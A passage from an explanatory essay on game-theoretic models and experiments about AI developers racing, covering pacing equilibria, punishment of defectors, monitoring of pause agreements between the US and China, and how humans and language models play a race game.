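Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. If g rises to 0.9 and the hazard is constant, the boundaries fall to 0.1 and 0.2. A greater hazard also helps, as does more patience if the worst danger comes late in the race. But when the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as a developer can.

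In this model, the disaster restrains developers only through the profits they would lose. A catastrophe that harmed the public but left both companies in business would not slow them down.

### A return to racing as the punishment

Developers can also make their speed depend on what their rival has done. In the simplest such plan, both pace until one of them races, and then both race forever. Fudenberg and Koh show that when the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, developers can pace permanently if and only if pacing leaves each of them at least as well off as racing at every capability level they will pass through.

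This punishment has no separate cost k for the developer that imposes it, because once its rival is racing, a developer maximises its own profit by racing too. Second-order free-riding doesn't arise either, since there is no enforcement work to leave to somebody else. The plan also works with only two developers because it needs no third-party enforcement.

If the developers carry out the threat of permanent racing, they race until disaster strikes, which endangers people outside the industry too. The threat also fails the renegotiation test described earlier, because both developers would want to return to pacing. Above the upper boundary, permanent racing is no longer a believable threat, but the developers can pace without it.

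Even if developers keep to a plan, it may not be the safest one available. Fudenberg and Koh find that when a developer's own progress raises its profit quickly enough, there is an equilibrium in which the two developers take turns at risky development and both earn more than they would by pacing.

### What rivals cannot see

AI companies have models they have not released, so Fudenberg and Koh assume that a new model becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only after a lag L. A developer that secretly races for that long gains a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can respond, and it keeps the lead if both then race.

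At hazards between the two boundaries, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. How short depends heavily on the hazard. Take the example above with a constant hazard, and suppose that racing would double a developer's profit in a year if its rival stood still. The longest lag that pacing can survive is then about

- 3 months at a hazard of 0.6
- 9 months at 0.75
- 21 months at 0.9.

The example discounts the future far more steeply than most companies do, so the pattern matters more than the number of months. Pacing fails below the lower boundary and can survive above the upper one, whatever the lag. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, track internal development so that rivals learn of a breach sooner.

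*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two developers that can stop only permanently. If each sees immediately when the other stops, and both know each other to be rational, they stop no later than the point where a developer would stop if its rival had already done so. If each learns that the other has stopped only after a long enough delay, they may race until a disaster occurs.

Fudenberg and Koh then add the possibility that a rival will never stop. In one example, each developer thinks the other is only 8% likely to be rational. When news of a stop takes 3 units of time to arrive on average, two rational developers can still agree to stop together. When it takes 2 units, each would rather wait for the other to stop first, and every equilibrium ends in disaster. When it takes half a unit, stopping first becomes worthwhile because a rational rival will soon follow. A modest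 improvement in monitoring could therefore be worse than none if developers trust each other very little.

### Three developers competing for a prize

Gan asks how much faster developers advance when they compete than when a common rule binds them all. The model covers a takeoff period, which begins with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three developers devotes a fixed 5% of its computing power to safety, chooses what share to devote to capability research, and uses the rest to serve customers.

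Arriving earlier improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize. A year's lead multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5, so a developer one year ahead of two rivals who are tied with each other wins 55% of the time. A catastrophe at any developer destroys the value of all three developers. Going slower gives safety research more time to reduce the danger.

With n developers, each accepts another month of delay only if that month lowers the cumulative hazard by at least

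nr + κ(n − 1)π,

where r is the monthly discount rate (0.25%), κ measures how strongly an early arrival improves the odds of winning (0.075), and π is the prize's share of the industry's value (one half). For three developers this comes to 8.3%. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would require only r, or 0.25%.

The gap has two causes. If one of three developers speeds up alone, the industry's hazard rises by only a third as much as if all three did, but that developer gets the whole benefit of arriving earlier. This turns r into nr. The second term, which is larger, comes from taking the prize from others. Under a common rule all developers arrive together, so none of them gains this way.

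| | Racing | Common rule |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for capability research | 50% | 0.06% |
| Length of takeoff | 18 months | 69 months |
| Chance of catastrophe | 75% | 6% |

Most of the values in the racing column are inputs. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and sets κ so that racing developers choose to spend half their computing power on research. The 69 months is a result, but it depends heavily on the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. If that chance were 25%, the common rule would allow 0.72% of computing power for research, and the takeoff would last about 48 months by Gan's formula.

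Cutting research by a factor of more than 800 makes the takeoff less than four times as long because Gan assumes that total computing power doubles every six months whatever the developers do. Even a tiny share of that power therefore eventually becomes a large amount. The common rule also does not account for losses to the public, and five years of near-standstill would be hard for any government to maintain. If the rule could add no more than a year, the takeoff would last 30 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 47%.

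### Adding developers

Gan's main calculation holds the industry's total hazard fixed for any given research share, however many developers there are:

| Developers | Computing power for research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Both terms of the formula grow with n because, with more developers, each is responsible for a smaller part of the danger and has more rivals to take the prize from. Four developers already race as hard as the model allows, devoting 5% of their computing power to safety.

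The first of these effects depends on the assumption that each new developer makes the others less dangerous, which may be wrong. If each developer instead adds a fixed amount of hazard, the reduction it requires before accepting another month of delay hardly changes with the number of developers. By Gan's formula, it is 7.5% with two developers, 8.3% with three, 8.0% with four and 7.5% with five. The total danger still rises in the cases Gan calculates, because more developers could cause a catastrophe.

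Crowded races are also more dangerous in other models, for different reasons. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) assume that the industry has a fixed pool of resources, and find that splitting it among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching their goal has a negative expected value. Consolidation can help in some settings. In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) find that extra teams can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill.

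### One developer's restraint, and the Accord

If one of Gan's three developers cuts its research to the 0.06% that the common rule would set, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This drop is 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three.

When one of n developers slows down slightly, the others slow down too only if the prize is worth more than n(n − 2) times what each developer keeps whether it wins or loses. Otherwise, they speed up. With two developers, any prize is large enough. With three, it must be worth more than 3 times what each developer keeps, and with four, more than 8 times. A company that wants to lead by example therefore has better prospects when it has fewer rivals.

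A voluntary pledge to slow down would not hold in this model, although everyone would gain if it did. By Gan's payoff formula, each developer's expected payoff is about 3.3 times as high under the common rule as in the race. The pledge fails because each developer chooses its research share once and cannot react to the others. This rules out the threat of punishment that supports pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Gan's result therefore describes what happens without punishment, and is too pessimistic for developers that can see a breach and respond in time.

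The White House Accord does not slow the race in Gan's model, but its audits could still make developers safer. If the audits led each developer to devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. But the developers would respond by raising the share they devote to research from 50% to 75%, which is all that remains after safety. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, the chance of catastrophe would be 4%.

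Open publication would do more. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and Gan finds that all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, developers publish with delays and keep some research private. Open publication would also help foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

### Reprisal between the United States and China

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed that states deter each other from a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that looks like one. The idea is called mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state would make this threat because a rival might lose control of a powerful system, or might keep control and use it to dominate others.

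The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) describes Plan A, which combines reprisal with an agreement. The United States and China make a deal in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Inspectors count chips and audit data centres. If the deal collapses, both sides are supposed to lose computing power, an arrangement called mutually assured compute destruction.

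*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as a promising alternative to racing but raises several objections. Sabotage could lead to military escalation, and it would probably slow progress rather than stop it for good. If AI projects became very hard to sabotage by other means, only the threat of a missile attack would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* raises a different objection, that if the deal failed after several years, both sides would have far more computing power, so the race that followed would be faster and more dangerous than one that had started without a deal. This matters little to somebody who thinks disaster is nearly certain anyway, but a great deal to somebody who puts the risk at 10%. Researchers would also have published algorithms that nobody was allowed to use, and a defector could adopt them at once.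 Over time, more companies and countries would become able to defect, so a deal designed for two players might have to restrain many. Destroying computing power if the deal fails is meant to solve this problem, but each side would have to believe the other would go through with it.

A milder reprisal is to start developing again. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines whether this is enough to sustain a pause between two countries. In an illustrative example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race, before paying for monitoring. A country that advances secretly gets 3.2 if its rival does not respond in time, but both get 1.0 if the rival finds out and restarts. The threat to restart is believable because a country that kept waiting while the other advanced would get only 0.6.

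Cheating pays unless the chance of timely discovery is at least

(3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0) = 32%.

Monitoring can be light at first, when a follower that breaks the pause needs 12 months to catch up with the leader. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, and after two years the follower would need less than six months. Inspectors then have less time to find the same breach, so they have to monitor more intensively. After 18.9 months, monitoring costs more than either country gains from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend this to 31.8 months, still only about half of Plan A's five-year pause.

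These dates depend on the assumed payoffs and on computing power doubling every six months, so a deal that limited the growth of computing power could last longer. A more evenly matched rival would make the dates earlier. A follower six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12 if it had as much computing power as the leader.

### Does a smaller field make restraint easier?

In selection models, such as the paired races of Han and colleagues, having few developers often makes restraint harder. In Gan's model, by contrast, two developers race less than three, and a single developer would choose the same pace as the common rule.

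The models disagree because their developers compare different things. Imitators respond only to how they rank against other developers, and a disaster that ruins everyone equally doesn't change that ranking. A developer that plans ahead compares its payoff with what it would get by acting differently, so it counts the disaster as a loss. Such a developer also causes a larger share of the danger when there are few others, at least under Gan's main assumption.

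When there are only a few developers, they can often observe one another and face a shared danger. Visibility and shared danger are separate advantages, and the models can vary each while holding the number of developers fixed. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, two developers with a hazard of 0.75 can keep pacing if their AI models stay hidden for six months, but not if they stay hidden for a year. With full visibility, the same two developers can only race at a hazard of 0.4, can race or pace at 0.75, and can only pace at 1.1. However, shared risk may not restrain developers if each fears defeat as much as disaster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that developers will dismantle safeguards if they see coming second as infinitely bad.

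However, Armstrong and colleagues found that teams can be more dangerous when they know more about each other. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, developers compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut corners to win when they learn they are close. Each team in Armstrong and colleagues' model decides once, so information can only change how hard it races. Visibility helps developers more in Fudenberg and Koh's model because they can also use the information to punish a breach.

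The number of developers matters when restraint depends on trust. *Racing to Ruin* argues that developers who see each other perfectly will stop in time, and this holds for any number of them because each stop leads to the next until nobody is racing. But a single developer that refuses to stop keeps the danger going. If each rival independently has a 90% chance of following the first developer to stop, the chance that all of them follow is 90% with one rival, 73% with three and 39% with nine. The United States and China have the advantage of being only two, but they would lose much of it if they could not see into each other's data centres.

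## Experiments on small races and small-group punishment

Selection models assume that developers copy successful rivals, while models with foresight assume that they anticipate how rivals will respond. Nobody can run experiments on frontier AI companies to see which assumption is more accurate, but researchers have studied people in two-player races and in groups of three or four who can fine each other. Participants mostly reacted to a rival's last move or to what they expected others to do, and few of the results look like people copying whoever was successful. When participants punished, however, anger seems to have mattered more than planning.

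### A race between two people

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers, and 340 of them finished. Each played one race against one other person, with both representing companies. In every round, the two chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also paid more in the round itself:

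| A player's payoff | Rival safe | Rival unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100, worth £2, but might then suffer a setback and lose everything. The loser faced no such risk. As in the original race model, the winner's risk of a setback grew with the share of rounds in which they had been unsafe. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

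Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their predictions that people would play safe more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that people's attitude to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, would affect how they played. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, people played unsafe 56% of the time at both levels of risk, and 64% of the time in a version with a maximum risk of 10%, which the researchers added later.

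The 90% version of the game is a poor guide to frontier AI because, at that risk, a player can do better by coming second than by winning. A developer could not escape a serious accident by finishing just behind the company that caused it. In the game, if one player is always unsafe and the other starts safe and is unsafe from then on, the winner of a race of average length has an expected payoff of about 12 after allowing for the risk, while the loser keeps about 17.

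### Reacting to a rival or copying success

The other results come from exploratory analysis, which looks for patterns that nobody predicted in advance. The main regression covers 2,888 decisions by 338 players, and its clearest pattern is that people tended to play unsafe after their rival had done so. Converted into odds, for players with an average gap between them, the estimates are:

| Previous round | Odds of playing unsafe, compared with after a safe round |
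|---|---|
| Both safe | 1 |
| Only the rival unsafe | 1.9 |
| Only the player unsafe | 0.8 |
| Both unsafe | 2.4 |

These odds help distinguish the two descriptions. When only one player is unsafe, that player earns 2.4 and the other earns 0.6, so either player would play unsafe next if they copied the more successful move. But people who had just profited from playing unsafe against a safe rival were no more likely to play unsafe again than people who had just had a safe round were to play unsafe. Their choices depended on the rival's previous move, as in tit-for-tat.

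The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind makes people reckless, is weaker. When both players had just been safe, the one further behind was more likely to switch to unsafe. This result was statistically significant at the 5% level in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just been unsafe, the estimates point the other way, with those further ahead more likely to stay unsafe.

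Even the reaction to the rival is uncertain. In a separate analysis that let each pair have its own level of risk-taking, the link with the rival's last move was smaller and narrowly short of statistical significance. Some pairs may have taken more risks than others from the beginning.

### What the fitted model says about selection

Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model of the game, using pairwise comparison. Players in the model are always safe, always unsafe, or copy their rival's last move after starting either safe or unsafe. With a selection strength of 2 and a mutation rate of 2%, the model predicts a sudden switch between 60% and 90% risk. *Humans Are More Diverse* gives the predicted shares of unsafe play, shown here beside what people did:

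| Maximum risk | Model with strong selection | People |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | 98% | 56% |
| 90% | 2% | 56% |

The best fit has a selection strength of only 0.01, with the mutation rate fixed at 5%. Payoffs run to about 120, so they still have some influence at that strength. In a population split evenly between players who are always safe and players who are always unsafe, the unsafe players earn 53 more on average at 10% risk, so a safe player comparing itself with one of them copies it 63% of the time. At 60% risk the unsafe players earn only 6 more, and the figure drops to 51%. At 90% the safe players earn 23 more, and unsafe players copy them 56% of the time. Payoffs still favor the expected behavior, but much too weakly to produce a switch from nearly all unsafe to nearly all safe.

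Models with strong selection therefore probably exaggerate how completely one kind of behaviour would take over. The 5% mutation rate is less of a problem for a small industry, since it is well within the looser of the two limits given earlier for four developers.

However, the figure of 0.01 does not measure how people copy each other. Each participant played a single race and saw no others, so none could have copied a strategy that had worked in another race. A model with enough noise would also match these results fairly well, whatever the players were thinking. If players chose among the four strategies at random, exactly half of their moves would be unsafe, which is already close to 56%.

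### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* tested seven language models in the two-player race, each against a copy of itself. In the first five rounds, unsafe play ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 were at 22% and 33%, and humans were at 56%.

The models also differed in what they reacted to. The rival's last move best predicted what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next, while the gap between the players best predicted what GPT-5-nano did. Claude Opus 5 was unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. This is much like the sudden switch that strong selection predicts, which people did not make. A computer search found eleven common sequences of moves. The human players used all eleven, while most of the models kept to a few.

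Only two of the models, both small versions of GPT, played in larger groups:

| Unsafe play | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

There is no steady trend with group size. A trend would be hard to interpret anyway, because adding a player also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions. Each combination of model, risk and group size had only ten races.

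It is also unclear whether a model's moves reflect an understanding of the game. One test of this used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not one of the seven. The model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time and could always look up the payoff for a round. But it correctly worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time, updated it after a move 22% of the time, and calculated an expected payoff 17% of the time. Larger models may do better, but the test did not include them.

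Prompt wording also had a large effect. Some prompts described the head of the company as more or less willing to take risks. Changing the description from the most cautious to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Human players' attitudes to risk were almost unrelated to how they played.

Neither study let players impose sanctions. Players could respond to an unsafe rival only by being unsafe themselves, which raised their own payoff for that round from 0.6 to 2. The race with human players suggests that people adjust to what a rival has just done, and sanctions can deter only if people do this. It cannot show whether anyone would pay to punish, or whether fines would make a careless rival safer. Because it had only two players, it also cannot show second-order free-riding.

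### Punishment among four people

The best evidence for that comes from public goods games, which include the pot game described earlier. The classic experiment is in Fehr and Gächter's *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (1999), published in a journal the following year. They put 112 students into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens a round. Each token a player contributed returned 0.4 tokens to every member of the group.

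The students played ten rounds without punishment and ten with it, in one order or the other. When punishment was available, they saw what each member had contributed and could assign penalty points. Each point took away 10% of the target's earnings for the round. The first two points cost the punisher one token each, and further points cost more, up to 30 tokens for ten points. Some groups stayed together throughout, while others changed members every round. Average contributions, out of 20, were:

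| | Without punishment | With punishment | Last round without | Last round with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same group | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| Changing groups | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |

In the groups that stayed together, 82.5% of students contributed everything they had in the last round with punishment. Players who contributed at least 14 tokens less than the others lost about two thirds of their earnings for the round.

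Neither selfish foresight nor imitation explains all of these results. Selfish players who planned ahead would never fine anyone or contribute anything, because they all knew which round was the last. An imitator would keep free-riding until it had seen free-riders do badly. But when punishment became available after ten rounds without it, contributions jumped immediately, before anyone had imposed a fine. People evidently expected others to be angry enough to punish.

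Angry players punished others even when doing so could not benefit them. In a 2002 follow-up experiment, no two players met twice, and punishment still kept contributions high. *Unobserved punishment supports cooperation* reports that people punished slightly more when fines were hidden from other players until later, so that punishing could not serve as a warning.

A person who is angry enough will pay to punish even when second-order free-riders earn more. It is less clear that companies would do the same, because a chief executive may have to justify to the board spending shareholders' money on retaliation.

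### Ten rounds or fifty

Punishment can raise contributions and still leave everyone poorer, because fines destroy money on both sides. Gächter, Renner and Sefton suspected that earlier experiments had been too short for the benefits to outweigh this cost. Yong (2008), in *Why punishment is worth it in the end*, describes how they had 207 people play in fixed groups of three, for either 10 or 50 rounds. Each token contributed gave half a token to all three members, and a player could pay 1 to take 3 from another. Compared with groups that could not punish, groups that could did as follows:

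| Length of game | Contributions per round | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|
| 10 rounds | 3.6 higher | 4.7 lower |
| 50 rounds | 9.6 higher | about 3 higher |

A player earns 20 a round if nobody contributes and 30 if everyone gives everything, so an extra 3 is a substantial gain.

In the first ten rounds, the most informative part of the long game, players contributed more and punished less than players in the short game, although the only difference was how many rounds they knew remained. Imitation does not easily explain this, since neither group had more past results to copy. In *Threat of Punishment Works, Study Suggests*, Bryner quotes Gächter as saying that over the long run punishment "just works as a threat" and people rarely need to use it, as the theory of repeated games predicts.

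In the fiftieth round, average earnings fell sharply. With no future left, some people took their chances and others punished freely.

A long horizon helps less if punishment weakens the people who have to contribute. Rockenbach and Wolff (2017) give the example of hunters who beat up a shirker. He and his attackers have less energy for the next day's hunt, so everyone eats less and is weaker the day after. Since punishment in these experiments tends to be heaviest at the start, such losses could cancel the benefits of a long horizon. Similarly, a developer that had to pay a large fine might cut its safety team first.

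### When players can hit back

Engelmann and Nikiforakis point out that the 50-round experiment restricted how players could punish each other. In real disputes, people who are punished can often retaliate, which changes the results considerably.

Kamei and Tabero (2025), in *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*, tested retaliation with 336 students at the University of York. The groups again had four members and stayed together, this time for 15 rounds. After the first fines, anyone fined could pay to fine the punisher back. In about half the groups, each member was a team of three students who discussed every decision for a minute in an online chat.

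Contributions were then only somewhat higher with punishment than without it, and the difference was not statistically significant for individuals or for teams. One reason is that people who fined a low contributor suffered about as much retaliation as people who fined a generous one.

The teams' chat logs also show that they fined others out of anger at low contributions, and fined back out of anger at being fined. Deciding as a committee did not make them noticeably more calculating, though the experiment had only ten groups of teams with punishment and ten without.

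### Hundreds of versions of the game

Experiments with different designs have given different answers, so it is hard to know which result to rely on. To address this, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) varied 14 features of the game at once in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*. Their 7,100 online participants played under 360 sets of conditions, in groups of 2 to 20, for 1 to 30 rounds. The researchers ran every version with and without punishment.

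Punishment raised contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had in the first wave, and from 74% to 82% in the second. But it reduced groups' average earnings. On a scale from 0 (nobody contributes) to 1 (everyone contributes everything), earnings fell from 0.71 to 0.63 in the first wave and from 0.72 to 0.68 in the second, though the second fall narrowly missed statistical significance. The effect on earnings varied widely between settings. In the second wave, punishment raised earnings from 0.63 to 0.81 in the best setting and cut them from 0.72 to 0.40 in the worst.

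Alsobay and colleagues then trained a statistical model on the first wave to predict the second. Whether players could talk to each other was by far the most useful predictor. Punishment worked better when they could, perhaps because they could agree on what deserved a fine and who should impose it. Longer games made punishment more effective only if players could communicate, which qualifies the result from the 50-round game. Frontier developers can also talk to each other, within the limits of competition law.

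A long game helped less when players could see each other's earnings. Alsobay and colleagues could not tell why, but they suggest that people may lose the will to enforce a norm when they see that others earn more by not punishing. That would be second-order free-riding driven by social comparison, and it is the best sign in these experiments of the behaviour that imitation models assume.

Two results fit the theory poorly. The number of players was not among the six features that most improved the predictions, although the models in earlier sections often depend on it. The strength of the fines relative to their cost added almost nothing, whereas f and k determine most of the outcomes in the punishment game. Alsobay and colleagues warn that their model may have missed a real effect of fines. The fines in the experiment also covered a narrow range, so the result does not mean that a token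 fine would deter a company from skipping a costly safety test.

### Standing in for boards and governments

Participants in these experiments had little at stake. In the AI race experiment, they could earn a bonus of at most £5 for about 20 minutes' work. They were also anonymous, unlike the heads of frontier companies. Fehr and Gächter prevented players from building a reputation because they wanted to know whether people would punish without one. Their results therefore probably understate how much companies would punish for strategic reasons.

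Boards and governments also answer to other people. Directors have lawyers, shareholders and weeks to decide, which may cool their anger but may also make them reluctant to pay for enforcement that benefits their rivals. The closest substitute in these experiments is students chatting for a minute, which provides some evidence about group decisions but little about accountability. The experiments resemble government decisions even less, since no student had to face voters or consider military escalation.

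Comparisons between conditions in an experiment are a better guide to how AI companies would behave than the absolute levels observed. A contribution of 17 tokens out of 20 does not show how much AI companies would spend on safety. But longer horizons, communication and the fear of retaliation change incentives for company boards as well as for students, so the direction of those effects is more likely to carry over.

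Language models are the weakest substitutes, because one sentence about an executive's character can change some of them from almost always acting safely to almost always acting unsafely. But they are cheap enough for researchers to use to find faults in an experiment's design before paying human players. A more direct test of the theory would be a race between four teams of experienced managers, in which each team could pay to slow a careless rival and the rival could retaliate.
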